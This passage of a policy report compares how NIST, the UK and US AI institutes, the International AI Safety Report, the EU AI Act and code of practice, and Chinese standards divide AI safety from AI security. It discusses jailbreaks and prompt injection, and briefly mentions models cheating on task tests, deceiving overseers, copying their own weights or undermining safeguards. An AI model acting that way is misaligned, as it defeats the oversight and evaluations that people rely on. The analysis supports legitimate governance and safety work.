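*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, deals with misuse more directly. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. It is a security document, but one author worked at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, and another at the UK AI Security Institute.

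For predictive AI, such as image classifiers, attackers' goals largely match those in traditional computer security. Attackers may disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev describes an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a class called "misuse violations".

A jailbreak shows why the older classes were not enough. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into giving accurate instructions for building a bomb. The service is still available, it has leaked no private data, and the output is correct. The event is serious because someone else may get hurt, which many people would call a safety problem.

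So harmful output enters this security document by two routes, misuse and integrity. The only attack that the index lists under misuse is "prompt injection", which apparently refers to instructions that the user types, as in many jailbreaks. The user is then the attacker. "Indirect prompt injection", in which the instructions are hidden in material that the model reads, appears under integrity, privacy and availability. The index also puts "misaligned outputs" under integrity. The medical experiment by Lee and colleagues fits the integrity route, since the patient would be the victim of the attack.

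Both routes require an attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so they don't cover bad medical advice that a chatbot gives on its own. The index has no entry for a person who simply asks for a fraudulent email and gets one. In this respect the taxonomy seems narrower than the 2023 framework, although it uses the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness.

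None of the document's corrections clearly affects this point. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index by Vassilev and colleagues, but the misuse entry is on the next page.

Protecting an AI system against attack can also make it less accurate. Vassilev warns in the slides that nobody can maximise accuracy and resistance to attack at the same time, so organisations have to choose priorities. For example, making a medical chatbot harder to manipulate could reduce its everyday accuracy, which patients' safety depends on.

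### Safeguards under ethics, jailbreaks under security

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office publishes a lexicon that sorts AI terms into categories. These include "Security" and "AI Ethics and Governance", but the lexicon has no category or entry for safety.

The lexicon puts alignment under ethics and jailbreaks under security, although it defines a jailbreak as a way to make a model override its "alignment safeguards". It also puts toxicity under ethics, so the same abusive reply could be an ethical matter if the model produced it unprompted and a security matter if a jailbreak caused it.

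The ethics category includes the entry for "trustworthy", which repeats NIST's seven characteristics. Safety and security are among them, so the lexicon makes them parts of a quality it classes as ethical. This is probably a result of sorting a long list of terms under a few headings, and is weak evidence that the military considers security a branch of ethics. The entry for "computational costs", in the hardware category, mentions energy only as a resource used in running a model.

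### Two requests, five versions of security

The sources word their definitions of "security" differently, which changes what the term covers. The table applies each definition to two cases. In the first, a user tricks a model into giving bomb-making instructions. In the second, a user asks for a fraudulent email and the model complies without being tricked. The classifications follow from the wording and are not official rulings.

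| Source | What security covers | Tricked into bomb instructions | Asked for a fraudulent email |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2021 draft | Withstanding attacks and unexpected or hostile uses | Security | Probably security |
| NIST, 2023 framework | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, by preventing unauthorised access and use; includes resilience | Security | Security, through resilience |
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Unclear | Probably not security |
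| Vassilev and colleagues | The 2023 concept, applied to attacks | Security, as a misuse violation | Apparently outside |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | A category without a definition | Security, as a jailbreak | Probably ethics, as "off-label use" |

The sources disagree more about the fraudulent email than about the bomb instructions. The military lexicon puts "off-label use" under ethics, and its definition includes making a model perform functions that its developers did not intend or permit. One sentence about resilience in NIST's framework leads to the opposite result.

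These differences can affect what testers look for. In the EU–US list, a red team imitates an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The military lexicon has one entry for AI red teaming under security and another for red teaming under performance and evaluation. NTIA uses the 2023 executive order's broader definition, which includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to find. A company that orders a red-team test without specifying a definition could receive a report that covers break-ins but not discrimination.

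## What do governments mean by AI safety and AI security, and why were institutes renamed?

In 2025 Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of the names of their government AI safety institutes. British ministers had earlier published definitions of AI safety and AI security, so the new name can be checked against them. The US announcement listed tasks but defined neither term.

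### Britain's working definitions

In November 2023 the UK government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team it had announced that April, into the AI Safety Institute. The government's plan for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives working definitions of AI safety and AI security. AI safety means understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms can be "deliberate or accidental", can affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and can be physical, psychological, social or economic, among other types. AI security means protecting AI systems from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them.

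The British definition of safety is much broader than those of ISO and NIST, which cover harm to people's life or health, property and the environment. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women is a safety problem under the British definition because it does them economic harm. A chatbot that writes a fraudulent email on request is also a safety problem under that definition, but it is a security problem under one sentence in NIST's framework, published ten months earlier.

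The British definitions mostly follow the older criterion of direction, under which safety concerns harm from AI and security concerns attacks on AI. The two overlap when an attack makes a system harm someone, as in the prompt injection experiment by Lee and colleagues, but neither contains the other. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights and never uses them has breached security but arguably caused no harm from AI.

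Jailbreaks are hard to classify because a user who tricks a model has not stolen or damaged it, and has disrupted it only in a loose sense. The plan avoids classifying them by putting both broken safeguards and poorly protected weights under the heading "system safety and security".

That heading was one of four areas that the institute expected to evaluate first. Another was "dual-use capabilities", abilities that could help criminals or attackers with, for instance, cybercrime, disinformation or developing chemical and biological weapons. A third was societal impacts, which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and damage to trust in institutions. The last was loss of control, in which human overseers can no longer constrain a system that deceives them, copies itself or adapts to their attempts to intervene. Bias was therefore part of both the definition of safety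 and the work plan. None of the four areas covered AI's environmental impact, although the definition's open-ended list of harms could include it.

The definitions had little formal force. The UK government acknowledged "debate and disagreement" over several of the terms and adopted its definitions only for that document. It also said the institute would not be a regulator or certify any system as safe.

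### A new name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the new focus as serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

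The table sorts these subjects, and two others from the 2023 plan, by the 2023 definitions.

| Problem | Under the 2023 definitions | In the February 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon | Safety | A focus |
| AI that helps with fraud or child sexual abuse | Safety | A focus |
| AI that helps with cyberattacks | Safety, and also security if the target is an AI system | A focus |
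| Bias that harms people | Safety | Not a focus |
| Theft of model weights | Security | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Safety | Not mentioned |

By the government's earlier definitions, the new Security Institute would work mainly on safety. The announcement does not mention the only problem in the table that belongs to security alone.

The name makes better sense if "security" has its everyday political meaning of protecting a country and its people from enemies and criminals. That meaning covers anyone who intends harm, whether they attack an AI system or use one to harm others. A previous government had written the definitions, and the government that chose the name had no duty to keep to them. But it did not publish new definitions with the new name, so a reader who looked up "AI security" in the institute's founding document would have misunderstood the institute's work.

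Loss of control fits neither sense very well, because a flaw in training could let a system escape human control, and there may be no enemy or criminal involved. It is a matter of national security only because of how much damage the system could do.

### The reasons, and what is wrong with them

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He argued that the new name better described the institute's work and brought it "into line with public expectations", though he offered no evidence of those expectations. He also pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. His economic argument was that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI unless it reduced the risks. The press release had similarly promised that a revitalised institute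 would raise public confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI.

Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which he described as ensuring that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Although his letter was about removing "safety" from a name, he still described a different team's AI work in terms of safety.

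There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way, since a small team of scientists might do the most good by doing what nobody else can. The 2023 plan had argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also named several British bodies that already studied AI's effects on society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

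The 2023 plan also noted that leading AI companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and that outsiders could not verify the companies' own evaluations. A grant programme for fairness research may not come with the same access. Moving work on bias to a team without that access may mean that nobody in government checks new models for bias before their release. Kyle's letter does not address this.

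His assurance that the institute's work "won't change" is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias, which had been in the institute's plan. Either the institute had done little work on bias, and the new name reflected a choice it had already made, or its work did change.

Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from the beginning, took the first view, saying in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". If he meant security in the 2023 sense, he was wrong, because attacks on AI systems came into only one of the four areas, which also covered safety. He was closer to the truth if he meant serious threats to the public, because malicious actors feature heavily in two of the areas and loss of control is also a serious threat. But that meaning still leaves out societal impacts, which had an area to itself. However, the plan may not reflect how the scientists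 spent their time, and Hogarth was in a better position than most to know what they had done.

### What the British institute studies now

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, the institute's current mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. Apart from the institute's name, the mission statement contains neither "safety" nor "security", and taken literally, it would allow the institute to study bias. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government.

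The AI Security Institute's featured research includes a test of how well AI models carry out cyberattack tasks. Two leading models with openly published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters for misuse because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's supervision.

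The other featured study, published in *Science*, used large experiments to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive. The 2023 plan listed persuasion under both criminal misuse and societal impacts. The institute has therefore kept at least part of its earlier interest in AI's effects on society, although its new name suggests a focus on espionage and crime.

Loss of control also stayed on the agenda. The press release did not mention it, but Kyle ended his letter by warning that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a research review with a section on loss of control.

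The British government still uses "safe" alongside "secure". The AI Security Institute describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and in October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

### Two new names in Washington

The US institute was part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It does not mention bias, whereas the British government openly ruled the subject out.

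Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed for too long "under the guise of national security", and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". In an article the following day, the policy commentator Paulo Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" and described the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

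"Security" has at least two meanings in the centre's tasks. The centre is to help improve the security of AI systems themselves, which is close to the British definition of 2023. It is also to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under the British definitions, however, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem.

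Some of the centre's tasks have more to do with foreign policy. It is to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of US adversaries, assess how the United States is doing in international competition over AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Safety engineers and most computer security specialists would not consider the last task part of their job.

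Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favourably described the centre as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", with support from both parties. A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

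Both readings have some support. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks fits MacKenzie's account, and the tasks on competition and foreign regulation fit Carvao's. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than either account suggests, because it favours risks that a tester can show today over those, such as loss of control, whose worst forms remain uncertain. But the list of examples begins with "such as", so it does not rule those risks out.

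In practice, the centre also studies problems that involve no attacker. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers competitions in which people attack AI models to expose weaknesses, but it also covers how models cheat on tests of their ability to carry out tasks. A model that cheats finds a shortcut to a good score, much like the imaginary cleaning robot that switched off its own vision. Under the definition that Amodei and colleagues used in 2016, this is a safety problem regardless of the centre's name.

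According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), the centre asked in January 2026 for advice on securing AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, warned that the security risks of these agents "may impact public safety". Here, "security" refers to the agents' weaknesses and "safety" to the harm the public could suffer as a result.

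The second new name came from a change in the US government's term for AI and had nothing to do with safety or security. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so federal agencies had to start using the term before it was legally defined. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks, as listed on NIST's website, are nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

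### What the US centre does under its current name

The centre's idea of national security includes chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. Earlier tests used openly harmful requests, but DualChem asks realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. It is meant to show how far a model could help a novice.

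Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually still answered when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

In this test, the model answers a set of chemistry questions, and nobody attacks or tricks it. The test therefore has no obvious place in the taxonomy of attacks on AI by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in 2025. Under the British definitions of 2023, it would be a safety test. The US centre, which is part of NIST, treats it as national security work.

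The centre has continued in this direction. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. NIST also lists another recent publication by the centre, on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents while training and evaluating models.

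Journalists describe the office differently. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) calls it an AI security center in reporting on a bill that would put the centre into law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses the name that Lutnick dropped.

The Associated Press (AP) reported problems at the centre that a new name would not solve. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings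 to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. NIST's draft on uplift appeared about two weeks after the article, but it is a guide to testing, not a report on how a particular model performed.

### A safety report with a narrower scope

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise its writers, who decide on the content themselves. The glossary in the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines safety as a system being unlikely to cause harm through "malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and security as resilience to technical interference.

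Like the British definitions of 2023, these definitions put misuse under safety, a disputed choice. By the report's glossary, the weapons and crimes that came first in the British announcement of February 2025 are safety problems, even though the AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat.

However, the report covers harms that its glossary's definition of safety leaves out. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two fit the definition. The third covers effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, which can arise even when everyone uses a system as intended and it works perfectly. For example, a company can replace its translators with a reliable AI model without any misuse or malfunction.

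An issue can also meet the definition of safety and still fall outside the report. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but a footnote in the 2026 edition lists them among the issues that its narrower focus leaves out. At least some bias would meet the definition as a malfunction, for example if a medical model gives worse advice to women because its training data contained too few of them. The definition does not clearly cover environmental impact, because a data centre uses electricity and water even when everything is working as it should.

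After consulting widely, Bengio and colleagues chose to narrow their focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, could address the broader concerns. They also cited the Bletchley Park declaration, in which governments associated "particular safety risks" at the frontier with misuse, control and cybersecurity, and recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader impacts.

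The declaration Britain negotiated as host stressed a few severe risks, while the institute it set up in the same month defined AI safety to cover almost any harm. The report's 2026 edition follows the declaration, and the renamed institute roughly does too.

Like Kyle, the report left bias to others. But it did not rename anything, and it described the decision as a division of labour without ranking the topics by seriousness, whereas Kyle's letter contrasted bias with "the most serious risks". The practical result may be similar for people who work on discrimination, and their objection is part of a longer dispute between safety and ethics researchers.

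Even the forewords to the 2026 edition differ in emphasis. The British minister's heading refers to "a secure future for AI". The Indian minister, whose country hosted that year's summit, wrote about equitable access and said that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion. This view is closer to the broad British definition of 2023 than to the scope of the report itself.

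### The research agenda from Singapore

Singapore held its second international meeting on AI safety research in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which covers only technical research and is intended as a companion to the International AI Safety Report.

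The agenda has four parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy and secure systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and making society more resilient. Bengio and colleagues made resilience a separate part for the first time because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough. Their examples include patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither requires changing an AI system, so AI safety research in this sense includes protecting the world from models that are already unsafe.

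Security is part of the safety agenda here. The priorities include defences against prompt injection, which would count as security under the British definitions, and hard-to-remove safeguards for open models. A section on biological and chemical "security" covers misuse, which would count as safety under those definitions. The contributors apparently saw no need to agree on the terms before agreeing on the research.

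The Singapore agenda also covers harms to ordinary users. Its policy area on mental health and consumer protection calls for research on chatbots that reinforce people's harmful beliefs, and for gradual releases modelled on clinical trials. Such research might have helped the man in the bromide case, whereas little in the British and US announcements of 2025 would apply to him. The agenda's table of contents has no heading for fairness, copyright or the environment, although the text may discuss them.

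Contributors came from the British AI Security Institute and from the AI safety institutes of Japan and South Korea, which still had "safety" in their names. One contributor was from the EU's AI Office and two were from a Chinese government academy. EU and Chinese rules set the boundary between safety and security differently again.

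## How do EU rules and Chinese standards draw the lines?

The EU's AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets separate duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Applying it does not require classifying a problem as AI safety, AI security or AI ethics. The EU separated safety measures from security measures only later, in a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Chinese standards use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

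### Protected interests in the AI Act

The AI Act is a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most regulators' work on AI. The Act treats discrimination, a standard topic of such guidelines, as a legal matter because it infringes a fundamental right.

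"Safety" therefore has a narrower meaning in the Act than in the British government's definition of 2023, which also covered unfair hiring tools.

For high-risk systems, the Act adds requirements aimed at the weaknesses of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. These weaknesses are causes of harm to the protected interests, so one event can involve both a weakness and a harm.

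Bias is a weakness that can threaten several interests at once. The amendment lets companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, infringe their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. For example, a medical model that gives worse advice to women could do all three.

The division still affects compliance and enforcement. A manufacturer that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration under that law covers them. Complying with that law does not satisfy the Act's requirements on bias. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights can also request a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products.

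The amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU cited all three interests to justify the ban. A company whose system has another purpose must still take reasonable precautions if users could foreseeably make it produce such material, and the precautions must account for attempts to bypass them. The EU calls these precautions "technical safety measures", so here it treats resistance to some jailbreaks as a matter of safety.

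### What a "safety component" is

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may have one of the uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws. In the second case, the European Commission explains, the system is high-risk only if the product must also be assessed by a third party.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* gives the old and new definitions of "safety component". Both cover a component that fulfils a safety function, and one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The new version adds that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance do not have a safety function.

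Suppose a lift has two AI systems. One keeps the doors from closing on passengers, and the other predicts where people are waiting so that the lift arrives sooner. Only the first has a safety function. But if a fault in the second could make the lift move with its doors open, the second would also be a safety component, whatever purpose the company states, because the amendment kept the part of the definition about failures.

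Like the ISO and NIST definitions of safety, this definition does not mention intent. It also omits fundamental rights. An unfair hiring tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the list of uses, even if the tool poses little physical danger to people or property.

The factory machine described earlier, which uses AI to keep its operator at a safe distance, clearly has a safety component. But under the amendment, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

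The EU also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 |
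| Enforcement of those duties by the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for systems that are high-risk as products or safety components | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the new definition of a safety component is therefore law, but the requirements that depend on it do not yet apply.

### Safety and security in the code of practice

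The code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers only models with "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

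The chapter's glossary defines neither "safety" nor "security", but the commitments show what each covers. Safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and releasing it in stages. Security measures protect the model and the equipment it runs on from theft and from unauthorised access or release. They include encrypting the weights, limiting who can copy them and controlling entry to data centres. Companies must prepare for attackers as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

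Samwald and colleagues classify jailbreaks under safety because safety measures have to withstand them, while NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the US military's lexicon list them under security. A company with customers in Europe and the US could file the same jailbreak test under safety or security.

Under the code, the difference between a safety measure and a security measure is whether the company authorised the release of a model's weights. Holding back a new model's weights so that criminals cannot download them is a safety measure, while stopping a thief from copying them is a security measure, even though the danger to the public may be the same. The security commitment no longer applies to a model once the company publishes its weights. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

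Under the code, security includes protection against "insider threats", which it defines to include AI models as well as spies and disgruntled employees. A company must therefore guard against a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The definition also covers accidental leaks. However, the code treats defending against a model that undermines its own safeguards as a safety measure, so the problem of an uncontrolled model falls under either the safety or the security commitment, depending on what the model does.

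### Fundamental rights, and signing one chapter

The code lists five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. "Safety" is only one of the five, although the chapter uses the word in its title for measures against all of them.

Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy are not among them. A company must consider both when it looks for further risks, but it has to fully analyse only those that are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must, among other conditions, be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weak models can discriminate too, so a company could argue that ordinary bias doesn't meet this condition.

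The rules on reporting incidents give rights a more equal place. A company must report within 15 days of learning that its model led to serious harm to someone's health or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights. The 15-day limit would apply to the bromide poisoning if the victim were a customer of a company that had signed the code and the company thought a link to its model was reasonably likely.

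The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers safety and security in one chapter, so a company can't sign up to one without the other. It can sign that chapter alone, as Elon Musk's xAI did. xAI explained that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright, and xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 other companies signed the code without limiting themselves to one chapter.

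The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign the code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. But signing does not create a presumption that a company is obeying the law, and companies can withdraw at any time.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) can mean safety or security, like *Sicherheit* in German. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese English-language news site, the word is used for both human control over AI and the security of content and computer systems. "Content security" is an established term in China and covers harmful content, which English readers might consider a safety matter.

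Translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose between "safety" and "security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft standard whose own English title was "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's translator used "safety" in most places instead and explained the choice in a footnote. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "security" throughout a passage on people's worries about AI, even where it mentions Asimov's laws of robotics. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, also uses "security" in the name of a document that most English sources call the AI Safety Governance Framework.

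Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can greatly change what a sentence means. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance and Development Trend Research*, Gui (2024), a researcher at a Chinese state centre for testing information security, wrote that the governance of AI *anquan* must follow AI's built-in *anquan* characteristics. The published English uses "safety" for the first *anquan* and "security" for the second, which implies that preventing harm from AI depends on how well AI systems resist attack. With "safety" in both places, the sentence would mean that rules should build on whatever makes a system harmless. With "security" in both, it would be about cyber defence and need not concern accidents.

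The rest of the sentence makes the published translation look doubtful. Gui includes stability, interpretability and transparency among the qualities to strengthen, which suggests that the built-in characteristics go well beyond resistance to attack. *Anquanxing*, "the quality of being *anquan*", is also one item in that list. The sentence therefore uses *anquan* in both a broad and a narrow sense, and a translator who uses the same English word for both will lose the difference.

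China's national standards use *anquan* in the broad sense. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* translates the final version of the generative AI standard, whose English title uses both "cybersecurity" and "safety" for *anquan* or a compound of it. An earlier version, which CSET also translated, listed more than 30 "safety risks", including biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It also specified how companies' models should answer questions about China's political system and history, and required companies to check the security of their hardware supply. In the draft rules on training data in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, *anquan* covers protecting people from physical harm, preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of the Communist Party.

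### The risks in China's governance framework

TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in 2024. The framework is non-binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. The framework's English text uses "safety" in its title but "safety and security risks" in a clause heading.

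Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, the inherent risks included discrimination, theft, tampering, adversarial attacks, and training data that was poisoned or contained improper content. A biased model and a stolen one were in the same category because the weakness in both cases lay in the technology, regardless of whether anyone meant harm.

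Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, describes a third category, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of large-scale AI use. These include job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, and ethical concerns such as amplified bias. Ethics is therefore part of *anquan* in the framework. Yet an official describing the framework's aims, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, spoke of consensus on "AI safety, ethics, and governance", as if ethics were separate.

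The framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it, so an attack and an accident can receive the same grade.

The table compares the framework with the European code. For version 2.0, the table combines SESEC's categories with the groups in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), although the categories and groups do not match exactly.

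| Problem | EU code of practice | Chinese framework |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that make a model misbehave | Safety measures must withstand jailbreaks | Technical issue |
| Theft of a model | Security | Inherent risk (version 1.0) |
| Bias | One of the risks to consider, but not always to assess in full | Technical issue; its amplification is a derivative risk |
| Disinformation | Always assessed if it could manipulate large populations | Societal risk |
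| Help with weapons | Always assessed for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Societal risk |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Addressed by a principle on trustworthy use |
| Energy use | The environment is among the interests to consider | Derivative risk |

Loss of control is the hardest risk to place in the Chinese framework. Science and Technology Daily says that trustworthy applications must avoid "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development", but it does not list loss of control as one of the four groups of risk. Sheehan and Singer found that concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models had grown since version 1.0, while the Party's attention to the content of information had not weakened.

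The more recent *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* avoids the problem by classifying risks by their effects. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the international group that produced it for the World Internet Conference, and many Chinese companies and institutes took part. The report treats "safety and security risks" together and divides them into five areas: crime and other misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society and people's thinking, and catastrophic risks, which include loss of control. It does not represent any government's position, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the framework is.

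### Does one word hide a distinction or prevent gaps?

Critics argue that the term *anquan* makes Chinese and Western policies look more alike than they are. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated as "AI safety" in the English version. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" and urges caution about Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". A foreign reader may take "safety" to mean keeping AI under human control, while a Chinese company following the standards may put much of its effort into screening political content.

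Chinese law adds to this concern because *anquan* is also the word for security in "state security". Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms, notes that the National Security Law of 2015 defines state security partly as the absence of threats to the state's power to govern. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime first. The draft rules on training data support the claim that *anquan* includes political control, but they do not show that political control always has priority over people's physical safety.

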